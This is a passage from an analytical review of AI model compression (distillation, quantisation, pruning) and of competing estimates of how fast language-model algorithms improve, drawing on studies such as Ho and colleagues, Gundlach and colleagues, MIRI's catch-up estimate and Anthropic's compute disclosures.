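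The comparison depends heavily on how good the reinforcement learning was. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a later model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning from the same 32-billion-parameter base. It averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, against 91.4% for a model distilled from R1. Another model trained by reinforcement learning, probably on questions that were too easy, averaged 85.1%. The top two scores are close to the maximum, so the two-point lead means little, but DeepSeek's experiment did not reach the limit of what reinforcement learning can do at this size.

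Reinforcement learning seems to need a reasonably capable model to start from. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, because the models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did better, reaching 22.3%, but the distilled student of the same size scored 55.5%.

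These scores are almost two years old, and small models have improved since. In Li's comparison of open models, GPQA scores for models of a given size rose by about two points a month. At that rate, models with 32 billion parameters would have closed the student's nine-point gap with R1 within about five months. But very small models still struggle with the hardest problems. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), students with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters came close to their teacher on school mathematics when allowed many attempts. On the 2026 AIME, when they reasoned at length, they succeeded on a single attempt at most a tenth as often as the teacher.

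A student can also match its teacher's main score but be worse in other ways. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects cases in which students were worse at judging their own uncertainty, handling unusual inputs, covering rare cases or refusing the right requests. In one study of code models that Wang cites, adversarial attacks lowered students' performance by up to 285% more than their teachers'. That is a worst case, and Wang doesn't estimate how common such losses are. But benchmark scores alone probably exaggerate how completely a small model can replace a large one.

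### How few bits are enough?

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number can take 16, and a 2-bit number can take 4, so each bit removed makes the rounding of a model's parameters coarser. A 32-billion-parameter model that fills 64 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter needs about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Reducing a model's numerical precision to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, usually lowers its performance only slightly. A 30-billion-parameter model in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) lost fewer than 4 points on most reasoning tests. A 4-billion-parameter model lost much more on a recent AIME, and scores fell further at 3 bits than at 4. Quantised models can also write longer answers, which offsets part of the efficiency gain.

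Performance often collapses when a model is quantized from 3 bits to 2. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, from September 2026, tested three models on 67 tool-use tasks in Polish. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 45% of the tasks at 8 bits, 51% at 4 bits, 46% at 3 bits and 15% at 2 bits. The other two models also failed between 3 and 2 bits. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) found a similar collapse in factual recall. At 4 bits, the correct answer usually stayed among the model's top five candidates even when it was no longer first. At 2 bits, its rank fell into the thousands and accuracy dropped to zero.

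The cliff doesn't always appear. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 2-bit models ranged from almost normal to useless, depending on the model and the task. Some "2-bit" models also use more than 2 bits per parameter when everything they store is counted. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 40 hard mathematics problems fell only from 67.5% to 50%. Including its lookup tables, that model uses 7.23 bits per parameter.

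Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a regular pattern in the damage. They trained 465 small models and quantised them to different precisions after training. Their formula is approximately

increase in loss = C · (D/N)^γ · e^(−P/p)

where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, P is the number of bits after quantisation, and C, γ and p are fitted constants. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. The loss therefore rises smoothly, but ever faster, which may explain why test scores barely change at first and then collapse.

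The formula also implies that quantisation degrades heavily trained models more. For a model of fixed size, training on more text can eventually make the quantised model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a heavily trained model stores more information in each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it.

This matters because developers now routinely train small models on far more text than the old rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The experiments used models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, so the constants may differ for larger ones. But if the pattern holds, quantisation has less unused capacity to remove as developers make better use of each parameter.

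Training at low precision from the start lets the parameters adapt to the rounding. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained this way, with N parameters of P bits each, behaves like one with N·(1 − e^(−P/q)) full-precision parameters, where q is another fitted constant. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same idea of an effective parameter count. Reducing the bits therefore partly amounts to reducing the parameters, so a developer can't add up the savings from both as if they were independent.

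### Removing parameters

Pruning usually does more damage than moderate quantisation. Zhang and colleagues list several attempts to cut the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 down to 3 billion. One method removed parameters without retraining. Their own method, MiniMA, pruned the model and then distilled it on 126 billion tokens to repair the damage.

| Model | MMLU | BBH (logic) | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (programming) |
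|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 46.0 | 32.0 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| Pruned to 3B, no retraining | 25.6 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Pruned to 3B, then distilled | 28.5 | 31.6 | 8.1 | 11.0 |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the pruned model had lost almost all its ability on this knowledge test, and retraining restored little of it. Logic and programming recovered almost completely. The pruning methods differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Still, the results fit the pattern in R1's students, where knowledge suffered more than procedures.

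A compressed model can be less efficient than its original. Xiao and colleagues compared the capability density of five compressed models with that of their originals. Meta and Nvidia had made three of them from Llama-3.1-8B by pruning and distillation, and Google had distilled the other two from Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The other four had fewer parameters than their originals, but their effective size had fallen proportionally more. Xiao and colleagues suspect that these models weren't trained enough after compression. Whatever the reason, compression as developers practised it in 2024 contributed little to the rapid growth in density.

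### Can compression raise the frontier?

Trained networks are clearly larger than they need to be. Most can be compressed to a quarter of their memory with little loss in performance, and a student can learn much of a skill from a far larger model. But in all these cases the larger model came first. A 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's R1 scored 55.5% on AIME, while the best score DeepSeek had got from direct reinforcement learning at that size was 22.3%. That is a jump in capability for small models, but it didn't advance the frontier. It made an existing ability cheaper and more widespread, and helped followers catch up.

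DeepSeek also cannot use distillation to get as much capability per parameter from the 671-billion-parameter R1 as from R1's students, because that would require a teacher stronger than R1. More and better training data might achieve this, but the gain would then come from pretraining.

Students sometimes surpass their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues saw this when the student was larger than the teacher and trained on a limited amount of text. With more text, the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's. A student that beats a weak teacher may still do worse than it would have with ordinary training. In the same study, only the teachers with the largest compute budget gave the 1.8-billion-parameter student a better result than ordinary training did.

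A more promising route is to repeat a cycle of search and distillation. A developer lets a model use far more computation on each problem than usual, for example by making many attempts, and keeps the best results. The developer then trains the model to produce such results without the extra computation, and repeats the process with the improved model. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used a cycle like this to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go.

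The search step can produce better answers than a single attempt. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME with one attempt and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many. But search adds little if the model is weak. A vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

DeepSeek tried to build an AlphaZero-style cycle of search and training for language and failed. A text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and the company couldn't train a second model to judge partial solutions well enough to guide the search. It succeeded with a simpler cycle when training R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The model made 16 attempts at each question, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Over 10,400 steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero had no stronger teacher model, so repeated search and training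 can raise the frontier of AI capability, at least where a program can check the answers.

It is less clear how far such a cycle can go. In *Solving Without Stopping*, distillation raised the share of problems that student models solved in one attempt, but this always stayed below the share they could already solve at least once in many attempts. The share they could solve in many attempts hardly changed. Those were small students learning from a fixed teacher, and a large model with a reliable checker may do better. But a cycle that only turns occasional successes into regular ones must eventually run out of problems to learn from, unless some attempts solve problems the model couldn't solve before.

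A laboratory can also use the computation saved by compression to make more attempts at each problem. In a rough test based on R1's results, many attempts by a small model were a poor substitute for one attempt by the large model. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its 32-billion-parameter student saves a lot of memory but little arithmetic. The 1.5-billion-parameter student uses far less arithmetic. If answers are equally long, 64 attempts by this student take about 2.6 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by R1. A vote among those attempts scored 52.7% on AIME, far below R1's 79.8%. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% with the same method, but its 64 attempts took about 12 times as much arithmetic as R1's one.

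Longer reasoning was a better use of computation. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and scores jumped. Quantisation can make such long answers practical sooner, provided the quantised model doesn't need many more tokens to reach the same result.

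## How fast are algorithms improving, and why do the estimates differ?

Better algorithms steadily cut the compute needed for a given level of AI performance, but estimates of the pace range from less than threefold to sixtyfold a year. A year after a $100 million training run, matching its result would cost about $37 million by the slowest estimate and less than $2 million by the fastest. Much of the spread arises because some researchers measure the loss of pretrained models, while others measure test scores, prices, or what it costs followers to match a leader. The rest comes from limited data and from companies' secrecy about their largest training runs.

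### Eleven years of pretraining

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and added some tests of their own. For 231 models they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the perplexity on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which both parameters and data become more useful over time:

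L = A / (N·e^(g·t))^α + B / (D·e^(h·t))^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years since a reference date. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double about every 8.4 months.

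They found the same pace, with the compute needed for a given loss halving every 8.4 months, or falling by a factor of 2.7 a year. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one, so the estimate is much less certain in the later version. The intervals correspond to compute falling by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year in the preprint and 1.5 to 64 in the conference version.

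The data are also consistent with more than one form of progress. The team tried about 90 variants of the formula, and those in which the scaling exponents change over time fitted almost as well as the one above. In those variants, the yearly rate of progress differs between small and large models.

### From loss to capability

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure, and the 2024 study left out everything that happens after pretraining. In their 2025 work on the capabilities index, Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from test scores instead. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F as follows:

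capability = k·ln(F) + b

The slope k is the return to extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The three LLaMA families, with four models in each, had an average slope of 0.168. The paper fixed k at this value, calculated b for the other models, and measured how quickly b rose among those that set capability records, leaving out distilled models. Since b rose by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

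Changing the slope from LLaMA 2's 0.20 to LLaMA 3.1's 0.12 raises the estimate from 4 times a year to 20. A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways. Less of the observed gain is attributed to compute, so more is attributed to algorithms, and each point of gain is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Across the model families, their range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

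One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. It tracks the models with the highest efficiency (b) at each date instead of the most capable ones. These can be different models, since a mid-sized model can be the most efficient without being close to the most capable.

### Falling prices

More efficient algorithms make models cheaper to use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled the cost of running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They found that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies caused part of that fall. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open models, which many providers can host and compete to sell, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.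 The remaining fall was about a factor of 3 a year.

For this result, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports an algorithmic factor of 3.22 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1.3 a year. The algorithmic figure depends strongly on which score one tracks, and it comes from a small set of open models released over about a year and a half.

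Over the same period, the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Frontier developers spent all their savings, plus additional money, on making models more capable.

### How fast followers catch up

The highest estimate comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The team estimated that the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, a decline known as catch-up progress.

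Critics objected that the result depends on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both used a lot of compute for the scores they reached. An ordinary successor looks like a breakthrough when compared with such an inefficient model. But excluding these models can also skew the estimate, because part of real progress is that developers stop training models inefficiently.

The table puts these estimates in a common unit, the factor by which the requirement falls each year. It also includes three results that Tadepalli cites. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied the fixed-performance method to image recognition. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated algorithmic progress in their work on time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older network designs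 with and without particular improvements.

| Estimate | What falls | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (preprint); 1.5–64 (conference version) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for a given accuracy on images | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training compute, judged at frontier scale | 2.2 | – |
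| The same, without scale-dependent gains | Training compute at any scale | 1.1 | – |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute | 3.6 | 2–37 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Training compute for a given index score | 6 | 1–50 |
| The same, most efficient models | Training compute for a given index score | 9 | 3–40 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all causes | Price of a given test score | 5–10 | – |
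| The same, algorithms only | Price of a given test score | 3 | 1.5–6.8 |
| MIRI's governance team | Training compute to match an earlier model | 16–60 | – |

Most of the central estimates lie between 2 and 10, and their ranges overlap so much that several of the studies could be measuring the same rate. The exceptions, 1.1 at the bottom and 16 to 60 at the top, each have a specific explanation.

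### Matching the leader or passing it

A rough calculation from the index suggests that the leaders' algorithms improve about sixfold a year, much less than the sixtyfold saving for followers. Tadepalli reports that Ho and colleagues attribute 0.30 units of yearly capability growth to software and 0.27 to compute. On their average slope, the total of 0.57 corresponds to effective compute growing about thirtyfold a year, the product of five times more actual compute and six times better algorithms.

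If frontier algorithms had improved sixtyfold a year, effective compute would have grown sixtyfold a year without any new chips. Even sixteenfold progress, multiplied by the fivefold growth in compute, would have increased effective compute eightyfold. Either rate would have made record scores rise faster than the index shows. Using the lower slope from LLaMA 3.1 raises the total growth in effective compute implied by the index to about 115-fold, which is consistent with sixteenfold algorithmic progress but not sixtyfold.

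Followers have advantages that a leader lacks. They can distil a stronger model or train on its answers. They know that the result is possible and roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also aim at common tests, which raises their scores more than their models' underlying ability. The first company to reach a given level wants to get there soon and may not care much about doing it cheaply.

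Catch-up progress is therefore quite useful for estimating how long a company or country can keep a capability to itself, but much less useful for predicting how fast the best models will improve.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of starting model

DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, in December 2024. The company estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes earlier research and experiments. Commentators compared the figure with the far larger sums American companies were spending. In late January 2025, as DeepSeek's app became popular, the chip designer Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day.

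Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that month that V3 was no jump at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year.
2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. On trend, an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less.
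3. V3 was not equally good. Amodei put the gap at about a factor of two in compute, and called that generous to DeepSeek.
4. Multiplying the two, a model like V3 should have cost up to eight times less than Sonnet.

Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits "a few tens of millions". So V3 was roughly on the trend, or a little behind it if Sonnet cost less than $45 million. Amodei had reasons to play down the achievement, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he argued in the essay for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The fourfold rate was also his guess, though it is well within the range of the independent estimates.

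A different starting model gives a very different result. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and V3 scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. That is at least an elevenfold saving in compute in five months, equivalent to an annual rate of more than 300-fold.

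Nobody thinks algorithms improved at that pace. The comparison mostly reflects the two companies' different choices. Meta chose a design that runs all 405 billion parameters for every token, although mixture-of-experts designs were already well known. V3 was surprising mainly because it showed that a company outside the small group of American leaders could train an efficient model of near-frontier quality.

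### Pretraining alone, or all of training

A study that measures progress by pretraining loss will miss improvements in reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The two models are 0.41 units apart on the index of Ho and colleagues. Based on the average relationship between compute and score, a gain of that size would take about eleven times more training compute.

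Estimates based on test scores capture this kind of gain, which may explain why they tend to be higher. But they can overstate it. For example, the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a version that could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered. The formula includes only training compute, so any gain from working longer on each question counts as better algorithms.

Falling prices can overstate algorithmic progress, because the price of using a model can fall while training gets more expensive. Tadepalli cites an estimate that training a smaller model for longer, so that it takes a tenth of the compute to run, requires 10 to 100 times more training compute. Distillation also shifts costs from use to training. These shifts are one reason why the raw price falls that Epoch AI found, which range from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test and the score, are larger than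 the algorithmic part, which is closer to 3 times a year.

### The size of the run

The lowest figure in the table, 1.1, counts only the progress that would have helped a training run of any size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of frontier models. Scale-dependent methods, whose benefit grows with the size of the run, supplied a factor of 2,700. Dividing 6,930 by 2,700 leaves a gain of about 2.6 times over eleven years, or 9% a year.

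The 9% is consistent with the 2.2 times a year that frontier developers gained, because companies that train very large models receive the scale-dependent savings. Someone who kept training models of the size common in 2012 would have received almost none of them. The gap matters most for predicting what happens if hardware stops growing, because past savings of this kind came alongside growth in compute. Davidson points out that the size of this problem depends on how one measures progress, and guesses that AI companies compare new methods with old ones every few months. Compute changes little in that time, so scale-dependence would distort such figures much less than it distorts an eleven-year comparison.

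### Who chooses to train large models

In a 2025 note on selection bias, Parker Whitfill raised an objection to the study of 231 models. A laboratory that has found a better algorithm may be willing to spend more on training compute. The largest models will then also have the best algorithms, and a statistical fit will attribute some of the algorithms' contribution to compute.

Suppose, for example, that one laboratory has a method twice as efficient as its rival's and, for that reason, uses ten times as much compute. Its effective compute is 20 times higher, but an outside analyst sees only the tenfold difference in compute and so overestimates the performance gain from each tenfold increase by 30%. Applying this overestimate to the thirtyfold yearly growth in effective compute above lowers the estimate of algorithmic progress from sixfold a year to less than threefold.

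The bias could also go the other way. A laboratory with an efficient method might use a smaller training run to reach its goal, and the fit would then underestimate the effect of compute. The index-based study largely avoids this problem when estimating the slope by comparing models within one family, but its estimate therefore rests on twelve models from a single company.

### When the compute is a guess

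Dividing capability by training compute requires a figure for the compute, which leading companies usually keep secret. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research.

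Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some of the models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Since June it has recommended that regulators lower their threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, so the low figure doesn't result from leaving out a compute-intensive second stage. But the claim covers only most of the models, and the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

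A reply in the same thread shows how fragile the outside estimates were. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about training runs, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, about what 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in a training run. Nesov based that guess on the price of using the models and on assumptions about profit margins and how fully the chips were used. After the disclosure, Nesov cut the number of chips to 25,000 and assumed that Anthropic had trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which roughly halves the operations a chip can perform in the same time. Together, the two changes cut the estimate to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

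If analysts overestimate a model's compute fourfold, they underestimate its algorithmic efficiency fourfold. How much this changes the yearly rate depends on the other models in the comparison:

- If the guesses for older models were too high by the same factor, the errors cancel and the rate stays the same.
- If only the newer model's figure was wrong and the two models are two years apart, the true yearly rate is twice the estimate, because the fourfold error spreads over two years. An estimate of 6 becomes 12.
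- If the older model's figure was the inflated one, progress was slower than it seemed.

Kaplan's disclosure makes the second case the most likely for recent Claude models, at least if outsiders assumed that Anthropic's compute was growing as fast as the industry's. The index-based estimate attributes thirtyfold yearly growth in effective compute to five times more compute and six times better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 53% of that growth, which is too small a share to call dominant. If compute per model had only doubled each year, the same growth in capability would imply that algorithms improved fifteenfold and accounted for 80%. Kaplan's description fits this second split better. But the thirtyfold figure combines several companies and ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover what happened at Anthropic in 2026.

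The disclosure has little bearing on the older, lower estimates, because the 2024 study used models whose size and training data were known, and the price study relied on what open models cost to run. But neither method can detect an efficient technique that a company uses only in its own closed models. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, estimates from open models lag behind the best methods in use.

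## Do the gains come from a few large advances or many small ones?

A thousandfold gain in efficiency over a decade could come from one large invention or from about 700 improvements of 1% each. The average yearly rate would be the same, but only the single invention would give reason to expect sudden jumps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which is closer to the truth by measuring how much each improvement in a modern language model contributed to its efficiency.

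### Putting the old parts back

Almost every current language model is a Transformer, a network design from 2017 in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Before that, the usual design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

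Most components saved little. A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, saved a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and newer schedules for the size of the training steps saved less than 5%. The largest savings came from AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters (1.67), and from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range (1.87).

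These savings also overlap. Multiplying the individual results, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the old design directly with the modern one, the saving was only 7.9-fold. For four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, multiplication predicts 3.55-fold and the direct comparison gave 1.33-fold. Testing changes one by one therefore makes each look more important than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

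Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the team took estimates from other research: about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brings the total gain to about 76x. Ho and colleagues' study of 231 models implies a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, so nearly all of it was still unexplained.

### A lead that grows with compute

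The missing gain turned up when the team varied the size of the training runs. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, and fitted the simple scaling law L = E + A·C^(−a) to each design, with the irreducible loss E set at 1.9. The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer in the style of 2017 and 0.093 for a modern one. Loss therefore falls faster with compute for a Transformer, and the compute multiplier depends on where one measures it. Setting the two losses equal gives

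multiplier ∝ C^(a_T/a_L − 1)

where C is the Transformer's compute, and a_T and a_L are the exponents of the Transformer and the LSTM. With the modern Transformer the power is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's lead about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the lead grew from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss got harder. At the scale of training runs in 2017, the fitted curves put it at about 77.

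The later changes to the Transformer barely altered the exponent. The team found only one other strongly scale-dependent advance, a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published a rule that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times more text. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that this rule trains large models on too little data. DeepMind's fitted formula gives a better split of about 2.8 times more parameters and 3.5 times more text.

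Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this rebalancing from the Chinchilla formula, without training new models. By their equation, it saves only a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for frontier training compute in 2023. At that scale, the whole reconstruction looks like this:

| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Compute multiplier | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
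| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

On a log scale, a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency is almost 12 doublings, and the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing account for more than 10 of them, or 88%. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

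The total of 3,360 depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total becomes 485 or about 36,000, even if the curves still match a result at 10^16 FLOP. The team has already revised the total once, from 6,930, which still appears in the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference and underlies the yearly rates quoted earlier. The factor of 2.6 for everything else has hardly changed.

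The LSTM may also be capable of better performance than these results suggest. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues concede this and mention an older training rule, long considered hopeless for Transformers, that worked fairly well once somebody found the right batch size.

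Correcting other errors would make the gains look more concentrated in a few large advances. The team treats mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree widely on the size of the gain, but if either is roughly right, mixture of experts is another large advance, along with the Transformer and Chinchilla.

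The finding that those two advances supplied most of the gain is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain, because it held in every variation of the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues tried. But the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models and many of the refinements in models like DeepSeek-V3.

### One history, two rates of progress

Scale dependence complicates measuring progress. A hypothetical laboratory uses one recipe, a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer, and never improves it. Every two years it trains a model with ten times more compute. The table compares its models with two baselines, using the fitted curves for the LSTM and a constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts.

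| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier over an LSTM | Multiplier over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1,100 | 2 |
| 10^21 | 2,700 | 2 |
| 10^22 | 6,500 | 2 |
| 10^23 | 16,000 | 2 |

The laboratory's algorithms improve by 56% a year when measured against the LSTM, but don't improve at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The second result is correct, since the laboratory has invented nothing. Gundlach and colleagues get 63% and 0% using their own assumption about compute growth.

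The fast rate is real in the sense that a developer who still used LSTMs would fall further behind every year. But frontier developers no longer choose between Transformers and LSTMs, and a high rate measured against an abandoned design is not evidence that the next recipe will beat the current one.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, uses a similar example to argue that much of the eight-month halving time is an artefact. In the comments on Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader objects that a fit to many models of different dates and sizes should avoid this problem. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit would show no progress. The objection is right in principle, but as the reader admits, the largest runs in the data are also the latest, so the fit can't cleanly separate the effect of size from the effect of date.

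### What better data contributed

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han did, and their results suggest a smaller role for network design in past gains. They used one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the combinations on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts aren't comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

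The gains from better data and better models hardly depended on each other. A simple sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer could have gotten most of the benefit of newer text with an old model recipe. Together, the two gains come to a factor of about 44. The comparison starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to that architecture, the largest advance in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

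The improvement in data was itself made up of smaller improvements. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections covered far more of the web, extracted the text more cleanly, and used trained classifiers to keep the pages most likely to help a model.

Patel and Han argue that model research was still important, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. In bigger networks, the training signal can explode or vanish, and memory runs out. They compare the change to replacing a sailboat with a container ship, which isn't necessarily faster but carries far more. An experiment at a fixed 10^19 FLOP can't measure that kind of progress.

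The factor of 12 may also be too high for large models. Junk in the training text harms a small network because its capacity is limited, but a large network may be able to absorb the junk and benefit from the extra variety. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat it many times.

How developers used their data mattered too. Andrej Karpathy matched the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with less than a third as much training text. But Gundlach points out in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same small collection about ten times. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, at a fixed quantity, was worth a factor of 2 to 4. The benchmark may also overstate the newer text's advantage, because that text is closer in style to the questions.

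### Seventy-seven records

The nanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of efficiency research as it happens. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes the contest. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. The original code took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

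The NanoGPT speedrun got faster without any single very large advance. None of the first 21 records cut the training time by more than a third, and the largest cut, from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, combined four changes. The next 56 records reduced the time from about 3 minutes to 1.43, an average of 1.3% each. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* divides part of this later progress into 16 changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds.

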